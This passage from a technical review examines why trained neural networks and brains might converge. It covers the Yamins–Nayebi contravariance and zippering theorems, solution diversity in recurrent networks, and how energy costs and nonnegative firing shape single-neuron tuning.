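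Contravariance is a narrower claim than the Platonic hypothesis, because it concerns only different solutions to the same task. Yamins and Nayebi turned contravariance into a set of theorems and concluded that convergence between trained networks and brains is "probably inevitable". Whether this conclusion follows depends on the theorems' conditions.

### Linear agreement and agreement unit by unit

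Cao and Yamins argued earlier that researchers should map a model onto a brain by the same principles they use to map one animal's brain onto another's. A common choice is a linear map, as in linear predictivity. The theorems concern how much such a map leaves undetermined.

Take two networks, A and B, and let $z$ stand for the weighted sums in a layer before the nonlinearity. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a single linear map plus a constant converts A's sums into B's for every input in the task:

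$$z^B = T z^A + a$$

The map must also keep different states of A distinct. The networks are strongly aligned if each unit of A has its own counterpart in B, with the same sum up to a scale factor.

Claims about tuning need strong alignment. A network with one unit for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges can be weakly aligned with a network in which both units respond to mixtures of the two. Only the first network's units would resemble the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded.

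### A copy rotated by 45 degrees

Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem gives conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment. Suppose A has two rectified units with sums $z_1$ and $z_2$, and B's sums are A's rotated by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Before rectification, the two networks are weakly aligned, because a rotation is a linear map, but not strongly aligned, because each of B's units mixes both of A's.

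Now rectify the sums, and let a unit in the next layer add up the two results. If $z_2$ stays at 1 while $z_1$ varies, the next layer receives:

| $z_1$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total in A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total in B | 2.12 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.12 |

A's total is flat and then rises, with a kink at 0, where its first unit switches on. B's total falls, stays flat and then rises, with kinks at −1 and 1. A linear map can stretch, flip or shift these totals, and different weights in the next layer can change their slopes, but neither can move a kink, so no linear map turns one total into the other. Over the whole plane of possible sums, A's kinks lie along the two axes and B's along the two diagonals. Networks that are weakly aligned both before and after the nonlinearity must have their kinks in the same places, so their units must match.

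The argument fails if the task's inputs never cross the kinks. Suppose all the inputs have $z_1$ above zero and $z_2$ larger than $z_1$. All four units then stay active, rectification changes nothing, and the rotated copy remains weakly aligned with A in the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi therefore count only "used" units. A rectified unit is used if its sum is above zero for some of the task's inputs and below zero for others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight.

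If two networks are weakly aligned in two adjacent layers, each used unit in the earlier layer has a counterpart. This leads to the bound

$$\text{fraction of A's units with a counterpart} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of units in A's layer, and $m$ is the fewest units that any network of the same general architecture can use in that layer and still do the task to the required accuracy. If a layer has 200 units and the task needs at least 150, at least 75% of the units must match. If the task needs only 10, the bound guarantees a match for 5%.

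Yamins and Nayebi also use $m$ as their formal measure of difficulty. By this measure, the same task can be hard for one architecture and easy for another. They do not measure $m$ for any real task, but they guess that $m/d$ is often moderate or high, partly because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the extra units are useful. Researchers could test this by repeatedly narrowing a layer and retraining the network until it can no longer do the task.

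Real networks are almost never exactly aligned, so a further theorem subtracts an error term from $m/d$. The term shrinks as the linear maps improve, but it contains constants that Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated. The theorem therefore shows that units must match once the maps are good enough, but it can't yet be used to predict what proportion should match in a particular pair of networks.

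### From the last layer back to the first

The first theorem assumes that the networks are already weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi work backwards from the output to explain why they would be.

Suppose the last layers of two networks agree up to a linear map. Each network computes its last layer by adding up rectified units from the layer before, and each unit it uses puts a kink in the sum at the point where the unit switches on. Since the last layers agree, their kinks must also agree, so the units that produced them must match. The networks therefore agree one layer earlier, and the same argument applies again from there, a process Yamins and Nayebi call zippering.

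Zippering needs more conditions than the first theorem. The networks must be minimal, which roughly means that no unit in a layer is redundant. A pair of opposite rectified units shows why:

$$\max(0,t) - \max(0,-t) = t$$

Together the two units pass on the number $t$ unchanged. Without minimality, a modeller could insert a block of such pairs near the input of one network and near the output of another. Both networks would still compute the same function, but their layers would no longer correspond.

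Other exceptions remain even among minimal networks, but they require special weights. Yamins and Nayebi describe one that took ChatGPT-5.5-Pro several hours to find, and they also credit the model with several ideas in the proofs. The exception is a pair of small networks with the same output but different middle units. A network of this shape has 15 parameters, but the exception needs one weight to be exactly −1 and two to be exactly 0, which leaves 12 free. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range would have no chance of meeting these conditions, so the theorem holds for "generic" weights.

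Small disagreements at the output can also grow on the way back. For approximate agreement, the bound on the fraction of matching units is

$$1 - \frac{e^2 \prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d}$$

where $e$ is the mismatch at the last layer, $L_\ell$ limits how much the mismatch can grow at each step back, and $\theta$ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match. Take a layer of 256 units, five steps from the output, with $e = 0.05$ and $\theta = 0.9$. If the mismatch does not grow ($L = 1$), at least 99.9% of the units must match. If it can double at every step, the bound falls to zero and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. These numbers are only illustrative, but the result is clearly sensitive to depth.

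### The saw-tooth between seeds

Zippering is named after a pattern reported in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. Thobani and colleagues trained AlexNet-like networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights, or seeds, and used a linear map to predict each layer of one network from the same layer of another. The map predicted the sums before each nonlinearity well and the activity after it considerably worse, but its accuracy recovered at the next layer's sums. The scores form a sawtooth when plotted against depth.

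Yamins and Nayebi take the drop after each nonlinearity as a sign that the networks use their units. In their view, the units carry both shared information needed for the task and information specific to the seed, and the next layer's weights remove most of the seed-specific information.

The drop also shows that these networks fall short of the theorem's ideal. If every unit in one network had an exact counterpart in the other, up to a positive scale factor, rectification would preserve the match and the scores would not fall. They do fall in the rotated-copy example. The networks therefore seem to be strongly aligned only in part. Li and colleagues (2015), whom Yamins and Nayebi cite, similarly found that independently trained networks shared some individual units, but in other cases shared only a small subspace, which each network represented with different units.

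Thobani and colleagues liken the sums to the electrical input a neuron receives and the activity after the nonlinearity to its firing rate. The saw-tooth therefore affects comparisons with brains, because electrodes that record spikes measure activity at the stage where a linear map works less well. To correct for this, Thobani and colleagues undo the nonlinearity, apply the linear map and then reapply the nonlinearity.

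### Transformers have units only in some places

Transformer blocks pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token to which every block adds its output. No nonlinearity acts on these numbers individually, so in an idealised transformer one could multiply the whole list by almost any matrix and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the function the network computes. The two versions would be weakly aligned throughout, but each number in one list would be a mixture of many numbers from the other.

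Yamins and Nayebi conclude that individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status, but that strong alignment can occur inside the blocks, between attention heads or between the hidden units of the ordinary layers. They use this to explain a negative result by Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who looked for matching units in vision transformers. Interpretability researchers who study the residual stream number by number may therefore be studying patterns that arose by chance during training.

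### Conditions that brains may not meet

Yamins and Nayebi state their conclusion about brains conditionally. It requires brains to be minimal and learning not to steer weights towards the exceptions.

They speculate that brains are close to minimal because redundant neurons waste energy. But some redundancy is also useful, since neurons are noisy and sometimes die. The theorems allow for exact copies of a unit by counting them once, but they are less informative about a population in which many neurons carry overlapping information.

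The argument from generic weights is weaker for brains than for fully connected networks. The exception described above requires two weights to be exactly zero, and most possible weights in a brain are exactly zero because most pairs of neurons have no connection. A proof for brains would have to show that exceptions are still rare among networks with the same sparse wiring. For artificial networks, Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that training does not select weights uniformly, but they see no immediate reason for it to favour the exceptions.

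The theorems also compare networks layer by layer. Yamins and Nayebi allow different widths and depths as long as the layers can be matched, and they treat a recurrent network as a deep one with one layer per time step. In that case, researchers would want a single linear map that works at every time step, which is a stricter requirement. A brain has loops at many scales and may not divide into matching steps.

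A more basic difficulty is that zippering starts from agreement at the output. Researchers can compare the outputs of two networks that label the same photographs, but nobody knows which part of a monkey's visual system would count as its last layer, or whether that part computes the same function as a network trained on labels. The theorems make convergence between networks with the same task and design more plausible, but they don't yet show that a brain must resemble them.

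### Many ways to keep time

Recurrent networks provide a more direct test of how far a task constrains its solutions, because researchers can train hundreds of them on the same laboratory task. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) point out in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* that a complex task imposes more constraints but might also allow more strategies, so it isn't obvious what to expect.

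Turner and colleagues began with networks of two neurons and four weights. Each network starts in the state (1, 0) and has to be in the state (0, 1) at time 10. They trained 10,000 of these networks and found at least three kinds of solution. Some networks settle at a stable fixed point near the target. Others enter a limit cycle, a loop of states that repeats indefinitely, and pass near the target at the right moment. A third group passes through the target and then decays to zero. Some of these solutions lie in disconnected regions of the space of weights, so the starting weights largely determine which one a network reaches.

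Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a "Set" pulse. It must then wait the same interval before producing its own pulse.

Some networks run through the same sequence of states in both intervals. After "Ready" they begin a countdown from the longest interval, and "Set" moves them to an earlier point in the sequence. If "Set" comes too late, the network finishes the countdown and responds before "Set" arrives. Other networks use different states for the two intervals and enter a limit cycle if the wait is too long. Both kinds are accurate for the intervals used in training, so they can't be told apart by their normal output. Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the 400 networks.

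The architecture also affected the solutions. None of the 400 plain networks used the type that was most common in networks with gated units, which control how much of their earlier state they keep. Other types appeared in every architecture that Turner and colleagues tried.

### When networks agree

An earlier and larger comparison found much more agreement. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks with different architectures and nonlinearities on three tasks. The geometry of the activity varied considerably, but the arrangement of fixed points varied far less. In a task that required adding up a signal, for example, the networks all integrated in a similar, roughly linear way, although they used different numbers of dimensions. The comparison of fixed points works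 only for networks that have the same number of them, as the vast majority did.

The difference in tasks may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Turner and colleagues also trained networks on one of the tasks from the earlier comparison, context-dependent integration. In this task, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and has to add up only the signal that the cue selects. The networks' solutions varied much less than those for the timing tasks, and differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the tasks in the earlier comparison require an informative output at every moment, whereas their own tasks require one only at the end of each trial. That would fit contravariance, because having to produce an output at every moment leaves a network less freedom in how it solves the task.

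However, requiring a continuous output does not by itself leave only one kind of solution. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms on command and to sustain each for several seconds. The loss depended only on how much of the average output's power lay in the right frequency band. The networks switched rhythms by activating different units, by shifting the average level of activity, or by changing the timing of the units relative to each other so that some frequencies cancelled out. The mechanism used for a given switch varied between training runs. Yamaguti and Nakamura call this degeneracy, a biological term for different structures that perform the same function. All the networks shared some features, including a largely separate population of units for the slowest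 rhythm.

So the duration of the required output matters less than how precisely the loss specifies that output. This supports a version of contravariance in which tighter constraints leave fewer solutions. It also shows why the word "hard" can mislead, since switching between four rhythms is not easy in the everyday sense.

Huang and colleagues (2025) varied difficulty more directly. According to Yamins and Nayebi, harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more alike across random seeds but their weights less alike. Yamins and Nayebi expected the first result. They explain the second by noting that many sets of weights can carry out the same computation, for instance when units are reordered or rescaled, or redundant ones are added. This explains why the weights can differ, but not why they differ more when the task is harder.

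The dissociation is mildly encouraging for neuroscientists, because two animals could have quite different wiring and still use the same dynamics, as the fly and the locust seem to do to track heading. But it also means a wiring diagram alone may be a poor guide to whether two circuits use the same algorithm.

### Penalising the usual solution

Trained networks may also agree because gradient descent favours some solutions over others that would work as well. For example, trained recurrent networks tend to use a few simple dynamical structures, such as fixed points, and to reuse them where possible. Researchers call this tendency the simplicity bias. For many laboratory tasks, it is strong enough that networks trained from different random seeds arrive at essentially the same solution.

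Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested whether other solutions exist by penalising the usual one. They first trained a reference network in the ordinary way. They then trained a new network with the loss

$$L' = L + \lambda S$$

where $L$ is the error on the task, $S$ measures how well a linear map can predict the reference network's activity from the new network's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A further network received a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

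Qian and Pehlevan penalised how well the new network predicts the reference network. The direction matters because a new network could copy the reference solution in a few dimensions and fill the rest of its activity with irrelevant noise. The reference network would then predict the new network poorly, so penalising that score would not prevent the copying. The new network, however, would still predict the reference perfectly. Qian and Pehlevan also excluded the part of the activity that determines the output, because two networks with the same output have to share that part.

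They used three tasks, each with a well-known solution:

| Task | Usual solution | Solution under the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Add up whichever of two signals a cue selects | Two lines of fixed points, one for each cue | Oscillations, with a different shape of trajectory for each cue |
| Remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three channels | Eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube | Oscillations around unstable fixed points |
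| Remember an angle during a delay | A ring of fixed points | A rotating pattern in which the code for the angle keeps changing |

For comparison, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary networks on each task, using ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. These networks consistently reached the usual solutions, and linear maps between them fit almost perfectly. The penalised networks still had fixed points but did not store the memory by settling at them.

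A network can hold a memory without settling into a resting state. It could store a number in the phase difference between two oscillations, which would stay constant while both continued, like the time difference between two clocks running at the same speed. Qian and Pehlevan mention a theory of this kind by Park and colleagues.

Under the training conditions, ordinary networks generally performed better than the penalised ones, which made small but visible errors in remembering the three channels. Outside those conditions, the penalised networks sometimes did better. In the angle task, one penalised network clearly outperformed the ordinary ones when both the noise and the delay were large, but did clearly worse when the delay was short. Another was somewhat better at adding up very noisy signals. Qian and Pehlevan examined only two penalised networks per task, which is too few to show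 whether these differences are typical.

### The task or the training

On these simple tasks, the agreement between ordinary networks seems to come mostly from training. Contravariance doesn't explain why 40 networks agree almost perfectly on an easy task, since an easy task should have many solutions. The penalised networks show that it does. These alternatives perform slightly worse, so fewer might remain if the task required the best possible accuracy. But that cannot explain the whole pattern, because the alternatives were sometimes better under harder conditions.

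Brains may or may not share this bias, and the evidence varies with the task. Pagan and colleagues (2025) studied context-dependent decisions in rats and also trained many recurrent networks on the task. According to Qian and Pehlevan, the networks filled only one corner of the space of solutions compatible with the neural data. A researcher relying on trained networks alone would have missed most of these solutions, and might have taken the agreement between the networks as confirmation.

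In other respects, recordings made during such tasks support the usual solution, because they contain stable linear codes for the relevant signals. Ordinary trained networks also contain such codes, but the penalised ones largely do not. For short-term memory, however, the recordings often look more like the alternatives. Several groups have found that the activity that maintains a memory keeps changing while the memory lasts, and Ritter and Chadwick (2025) report signs of rotating activity in monkey prefrontal cortex.

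For harder tasks such as recognising objects, the cause of the agreement is still unknown. Huang and colleagues' result and the partial alignment between AlexNet seeds both fit contravariance. But networks that differ only in their seed share a design, a dataset and a training procedure, so their agreement could come from training rather than the task. Qian and Pehlevan's method could distinguish these explanations. Increasing the penalty on similarity should ruin performance if a hard task allows only one kind of solution, but should produce unfamiliar networks that do the task about as well if the agreement comes from training. Qian and Pehlevan suggest trying this with networks that have to learn many tasks at once.

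Yamins and Nayebi conclude from their theorems that neuroscientists should replace simple laboratory tasks with harder, more natural ones, which few networks can solve by accident. The results from recurrent networks support this advice even if training causes much of the agreement, because a network's solution depends most on how it was trained when the task is simple. But simple tasks also make it easiest for researchers to work out the algorithm. If researchers keep using them, a hundred networks from the same training procedure amount to roughly one hypothesis about the brain, and researchers need other methods to generate competing ones.

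## How nonnegative firing and energy costs shape single neurons

Networks that share an algorithm can still have very different single units. Yet brains contain many neurons that respond to one recognisable variable, such as heading or the angle of an edge, and trained networks contain some units like them. This may be because firing rates cannot be negative, and firing and connections both use energy.

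### What training leaves open

Training leaves a network's hidden activity largely free, which is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. It multiplies its input $x$ by weights $W_1$ to get the hidden activity $h = W_1x$, and multiplies $h$ by $W_2$ to get the output. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)$$

The network on the right gives the same output as the one on the left for every input, but its hidden activity is $Gh$ instead of $h$. The matrix $G$ can stretch the activity, rotate it, or mix every unit with every other.

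In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the complete set of solutions for such networks. For a network that has to learn where each of several items belongs in a hierarchy, they found weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden activity, plotted as one point per item, forms the shape of an elephant. The distances between the points carry no information about the hierarchy. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they reshaped the activity of the 1,024 rectified hidden units into a picture of two elephants, and the network still put every training image in the same class as before.

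Similarity scores can be a poor guide to whether two networks compute the same function. In simulations with linear networks, Braun and colleagues found that linear predictivity depended mainly on how constrained the two networks' hidden activity was, and much less on whether they computed the same function. An unconstrained network passes on information that its task doesn't require, so a weighted sum of its units can predict the activity of a network that computes a different function.

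A penalty on squared weights removes most of the freedom to choose among weights that compute the same function. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, whose two weights must multiply to 6. Weights of 1 and 6 have a sum of squares of 37, but the sum falls to its minimum of 12 when both weights are about 2.45. For larger networks, Braun and colleagues proved that when the squared weights are minimised, the data alone determine how similar the hidden patterns are for every pair of inputs. Whittington and Dorrell describe the resulting configuration as unique to the function, which is slightly too strong, because rotating the hidden activity changes neither the similarities nor the sum of squared weights. A single unit can therefore still respond to any mixture of variables.

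Unreliable connections create a similar pressure even if nobody imposes a penalty. If small errors $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ disturb the weights of the single-unit network, its output changes by about $(\epsilon_2w_1 + w_2\epsilon_1)x$, so large weights amplify the errors. For the full network, with suitably scaled noise, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2\Big) + \text{constant}$$

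where $X$ holds the $P$ training inputs. The first term is the squared hidden activity and the second the squared output weights. A network that must tolerate noisy synapses therefore does best with the same solutions as one that must save energy on firing and output connections. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect, and neither does a demand for good performance on new data. Braun and colleagues add that gradient descent may favour such economical solutions by itself, which could be part of the simplicity bias in recurrent networks.

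### Scaling, mixing and swapping neurons

Some changes to single neurons leave the computation unchanged. Whittington and Dorrell describe these changes as symmetries, and each symmetry disappears under a different biological constraint.

| Symmetry | Change to the neurons | How the output stays the same | What breaks the symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One neuron fires twice as much | Its outgoing weights halve | The energy cost of firing and connections |
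| Rotation | Neurons respond to mixtures of variables | The next layer separates the mixtures | Firing rates cannot be negative |
| Permutation | Two neurons exchange roles | They exchange connections as well | The cost of long wires, and genetic cell types |

The contravariance theorems also relied on rectification to rule out rotated copies of a network. But they concern only whether two networks have matching units. We can use energy costs to predict what those units respond to.

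### Two neurons and two variables

Suppose two neurons have to encode two independent variables, $x$ and $y$, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron encodes one variable, it needs an offset of 1 to keep its rate from going below zero:

$$z_1 = x + 1, \qquad z_2 = y + 1$$

The mean of $x^2$ is 1/3, so the mean squared activity of each neuron is $1/3 + 1$, and the total for both is 2.67.

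If the neurons instead encode mixtures at 45 degrees, $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$, they carry the same information, and the next layer can recover $x$ and $y$ just as easily. But both mixtures can fall to −1.41, the first when both variables are at their minimum and the second when $x$ is at its minimum and $y$ at its maximum. Both neurons therefore need an offset of 1.41. Each neuron's energy cost is now $1/3 + 2$, for a total of 4.67. The increase comes entirely from the larger offsets.

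Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved the general version. Let neuron $j$ respond to variable $k$ with weight $M_{jk}$, and let every variable be independent of the others, with variance $\sigma^2$ and a range from $-a$ to $a$. With the smallest possible offsets, the mean squared activity is

$$(\sigma^2 + a^2)\sum_{j,k} M_{jk}^2 \;+\; a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l} |M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

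If the population's total variance is fixed, so is the first term. The second term is the amount that mixing adds, and it is zero only when every neuron responds to at most one variable. In the example above, it is 2, the difference between 4.67 and 2.67.

Simulations gave the same result in networks that never received the variables separately. Whittington and colleagues gave networks linear combinations of six independent variables and trained them to produce different linear combinations. With nonnegative activity and penalties on both activity and weights, the hidden units specialised in single variables. Removing any one of these three constraints made the units respond to mixtures. When they also distorted the inputs nonlinearly, units in the early layers of a deep network still responded to mixtures, while units in the later layers specialised.

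They also modelled an animal that has to know its position both in a room and relative to objects that move between tasks. With rectified units, the model developed grid cells and a separate population of cells that fired at a particular distance and direction from an object. Experimenters have found the second type in the entorhinal cortex too. Without rectification, the model developed a single population of cells whose firing had many shapeless peaks.

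Jacob Zavatone-Veth found a significant gap in the proof after publication. The proof covers only neurons whose activity is a linear function of the variables plus an offset. Rectified neurons can avoid the offset by working in the opposite pairs described earlier, which together pass on both positive and negative values. Whittington and colleagues show in their correction that four such neurons can encode the two 45-degree mixtures with a mean squared activity of 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same total squared read-out weights.

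Four neurons that represent $x$ and $y$ separately in this way also have an energy use of 2/3. So for paired neurons, penalising squared activity doesn't favour keeping the variables separate. If energy use depends on total firing instead of its square, the mixtures use slightly less energy, 0.94 compared with 1. The argument that neurons specialise in nonlinear networks therefore depends on simulations.

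### Cutting the corners

Mixing takes extra energy because both variables can be at their extremes at the same time. If the possible pairs of $x$ and $y$ fill a disc of radius 1 instead of a square, $x$ must be zero whenever $y$ is −1. The lowest value of a mixture is then −1 at every angle. Every pair of neurons at right angles needs the same offsets and uses 2.5 units of energy, so minimizing energy no longer favors one variable per neuron.

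If the pairs fill a diamond with its corners on the axes, mixing is better. The two 45-degree mixtures need offsets of only 0.71, which lowers the energy cost from 2.33 to 1.33. The diamond is a smaller square turned by 45 degrees, and the neurons align with its sides.

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) turned this into an exact condition for neurons with linear responses. For two uncorrelated variables that both run from −1 to 1, the neurons specialise if the smallest convex outline around all the pairs of values that occur encloses a circle of radius 1. The neurons therefore still specialise if all four corners are cut equally off the square of possible pairs, up to the point where it becomes a regular octagon with 17% less area. When the variables are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse.

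The condition is weaker than independence, because two variables can be strongly correlated and still occur in all four extreme combinations. It can also depend on a single data point, as in a dataset Dorrell and colleagues built where removing one point changed the best code from specialised to mixed. A standard measure of statistical dependence did not predict which of their datasets would produce specialised neurons.

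The next test of the idea used nonlinear networks. One network received images with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in, and which of nine positions within that region. When all combinations of region and position occurred, the hidden units specialised in one or the other. Removing combinations of extreme values made the units increasingly mix the two. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not, although this changed the data more drastically. Correlating region and position while keeping every combination possible also caused less mixing than removing extreme combinations, when the statistical dependence was the same.

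When a recurrent network has to produce two rhythms, the ratio of their frequencies determines which combinations of values occur. If one frequency is a multiple of the other, the rhythms never reach large corners of the range of possible combinations, and single neurons mix the two. If the ratio is irrational, nearly every combination eventually occurs, and different neurons represent each rhythm. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that grid modules use separate neurons for this reason.

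The theory also offers an explanation for the conflicting results of two experiments from 2019. Boccara and colleagues found that grid patterns warped towards rewards, so the cells responded to both position and reward. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the patterns but left the cells purely spatial. Dorrell and colleagues point out that the animals in Butler and colleagues' experiment sometimes foraged for randomly placed rewards, so every combination of position and reward could occur. Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed for the day, which ruled some combinations out. Whittington and colleagues attributed the warping to a loss of independence between position and reward, but the two were also dependent in Butler and colleagues' experiment, where rewards were much more likely in some places than in others.

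In a simulation of the two designs, separate neurons encoded position and reward even as the share of rooms with fixed rewards grew, and neurons mixed the two only when every room had fixed rewards. Nobody has yet run this experiment in animals. Their neurons would probably start mixing position and reward somewhat earlier, because the theory assumes that neurons encode even the rarest events perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, the best code ignored very rare combinations.

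*Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives conditions under which all the best nonnegative codes contain the same neurons, possibly in a different order. When those conditions hold, the task and the constraints determine every neuron's tuning.

### Two neurons or four

So far, the constraints have affected how neurons express an algorithm. They can also affect which algorithm a network learns. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, studied this with four data points:

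| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $\Delta$ | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | $-\Delta$ | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | $-\Delta$ | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | $\Delta$ | +1 |

The label is positive when $x$ and $y$ have the same sign. This is the XOR problem, which no weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ can solve. The third coordinate, $z$, provides a shortcut because its sign equals the label. A network with one rectified hidden layer can use this shortcut with two hidden neurons, one for positive $z$ and one for negative $z$. It can also solve the problem from $x$ and $y$ alone with four hidden neurons, each responding to one data point.

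Whittington and Dorrell calculated the squared weights that each solution needs. In the shortcut solution, a neuron with incoming weight $\alpha$ and outgoing weight $\beta$ must satisfy $\alpha\beta\Delta = 1$. The cost of two such neurons is lowest when $\alpha = \beta$. In the other solution, each neuron's incoming weights point towards its data point, which lies at a distance $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$ from the origin, so the same reasoning applies with this distance in place of $\Delta$. The totals are

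$$\text{two neurons: } \frac{4}{\Delta} \qquad\qquad \text{four neurons: } \frac{8}{\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}}$$

At $\Delta = 0.5$, the energy cost is 8 with two neurons and 5.3 with four. At $\Delta = 1$, it is 4 with two neurons and 4.6 with four. The costs are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$, so a small change in the data around this value can change which algorithm has the lower cost.

Jarvis and colleagues had found the same threshold by comparing how fast gradient descent learns the two solutions. In their simulations, networks with 128 rectified hidden units behaved like whichever solution was faster to learn. The networks therefore switched to the four-neuron solution although the shortcut was still available. Because both explanations give the same threshold, we can't tell from this task whether cost or learning speed determines which solution networks learn in general.

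Both algorithms give identical outputs for the four points, but their single units respond differently. A unit in the shortcut solution responds to both points with the same label, while a unit in the four-neuron solution responds to only one point. Population activity also distinguishes the solutions, since points with the same label produce the same activity only in the shortcut solution. The solutions can also disagree on a new input. If $\Delta$ is 0.5, the shortcut labels the point (1, 1, −0.5) negative and the four-neuron solution labels it positive.

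Whittington and Dorrell argue that constraints on energy and firing can make single neurons unusually informative about an algorithm, though they accept that single neurons are not the only evidence. For example, grid cells and place cells are obviously different when recorded one at a time, but their population activity can look very similar after a standard reduction to a few dimensions.

### Where each neuron sits

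Nonnegativity and energy costs leave one symmetry intact, in which two neurons swap both their roles and their connections. In a real brain, that swap would change the length of the wires. Suppose six neurons sit in a row, three prefer vertical edges and three prefer horizontal, and each connects to the others with the same preference. If the two types alternate, the connections total 16 steps. If each type sits together, they total 8. The neurons have the same tuning and perform the same computation in both arrangements.

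In many mammals, the visual cortex has orderly maps in which neighbouring neurons prefer similar edge angles. At points called pinwheels, all the angles meet like the spokes of a wheel. Whittington and Dorrell cite several models in which constraints related to wiring reproduce this order. They include networks by Margalit and colleagues (2024) that developed realistic maps of the visual cortex, and an earlier wire-length model of pinwheels by Koulakov and Chklovskii.

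These models support the view that wiring costs explain where neurons sit. It is less clear whether they also affect tuning. In the row of six neurons they don't, because the neurons can be rearranged without changing performance. But if a network has to trade wire length against performance, it might shorten its wiring by making neighbouring neurons respond more alike, which would change what they encode.

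Genetic cell types also prevent neurons from exchanging roles; for example, a dopamine neuron can't take the role of a neuron that releases a different transmitter. Whittington and Dorrell add that some types that look genetic may not need a genetic explanation, since nonnegativity and energy costs alone can separate neurons into types.

### Which details matter

These results are the main support for Whittington and Dorrell's thesis that only a few biological details shape the brain's algorithms. They also partly explain why trained networks resemble brains. Many ordinary networks have rectified units, and engineers often penalise large weights to improve performance on new data. Networks with both features share two of the important constraints with brains, although engineers did not add them to make the networks more brain-like.

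Costs on firing rates cannot explain effects that depend on spike timing, because rates don't record when spikes occur. Whittington and Dorrell cite work by Stopfer and colleagues, who found that disrupting the synchrony of neurons that encode odours made it harder to tell odours apart.

Learning rules are harder to classify. A synapse presumably changes according to signals available nearby, whereas backpropagation uses information from the whole network. Whittington and Dorrell mention this as a real constraint, but later list learning rules among the details that probably don't shape the algorithm. Both can be true if learning rules affect how the brain finds an algorithm but not which one it finds. Jarvis and colleagues' account of the four data points is a reason to doubt this. If a network ends up with whichever solution it learns faster, a different learning rule could change which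 solution that is without changing how much energy either solution uses.

The most common challenge comes from neurons that respond to several variables at once, as many neurons in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus do. Some of this mixing helps computation. Suppose a downstream neuron should fire when exactly one of two lights is on, and it receives input from one neuron per light. If either light alone raises the summed input, both together raise it further, so no threshold can make the neuron fire for one light but not for both. Adding a third input neuron that fires only when both lights are on solves this. If the first two inputs have weights of 1 and the third has a weight of −2, the sum is zero when both lights are on. Rigotti and colleagues proposed in 2013 that mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex make this kind of computation possible.

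Mixing can also result from learning. Jarvis and colleagues trained rectified networks to report an object's properties in three contexts. The networks developed groups of units that were each active in two contexts, rather than separate units for each context. Each group made some errors, which other groups corrected. Reusing units reduced the loss fastest, and the tendency to reuse them became stronger with more contexts and more layers.

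Dorrell and colleagues accept that some mixing serves computation, as in the conjunctive grid cells that update position. But they propose that mixing can also save energy when some combinations of the variables never occur, and that neurons can appear mixed when the analysis omits a variable they encode. They simulated an animal that tracks three objects whose positions are correlated, and each neuron in the network encoded a single object. When they analysed the neurons using only two of the objects, those that encoded the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

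Mixed neurons also don't prove that a network's computations are mixed. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that a network can keep independent computations in separate subspaces of its population activity even when no neuron is dedicated to one function.

The theory of specialisation could be made to fit almost any recording. If neurons specialise, one can say the variables had a wide enough joint range, and if they don't, that a combination was missing, the experimenters overlooked a variable, or the computation required mixing. A fair test would have to specify the variables and their ranges in advance. Experimenters could then remove extreme combinations of those variables from an animal's surroundings, remove an equal number of ordinary ones for comparison, and see whether only the first change makes previously specialised neurons start mixing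 variables.

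## Reading an algorithm from network dynamics

The steps of a recurrent network's algorithm appear in how its activity changes over time, and tuning alone doesn't reveal them. Researchers can work them out systematically for a trained network because they know all its weights and can start it from any state. This is harder for brains, because researchers know few of the weights and record only some of the neurons.

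### Memory in one unit and two

The simplest memory is a single unit that excites itself with weight $w$. Without a nonlinearity, the rate equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + wx + u = -(1-w)\,x + u$$

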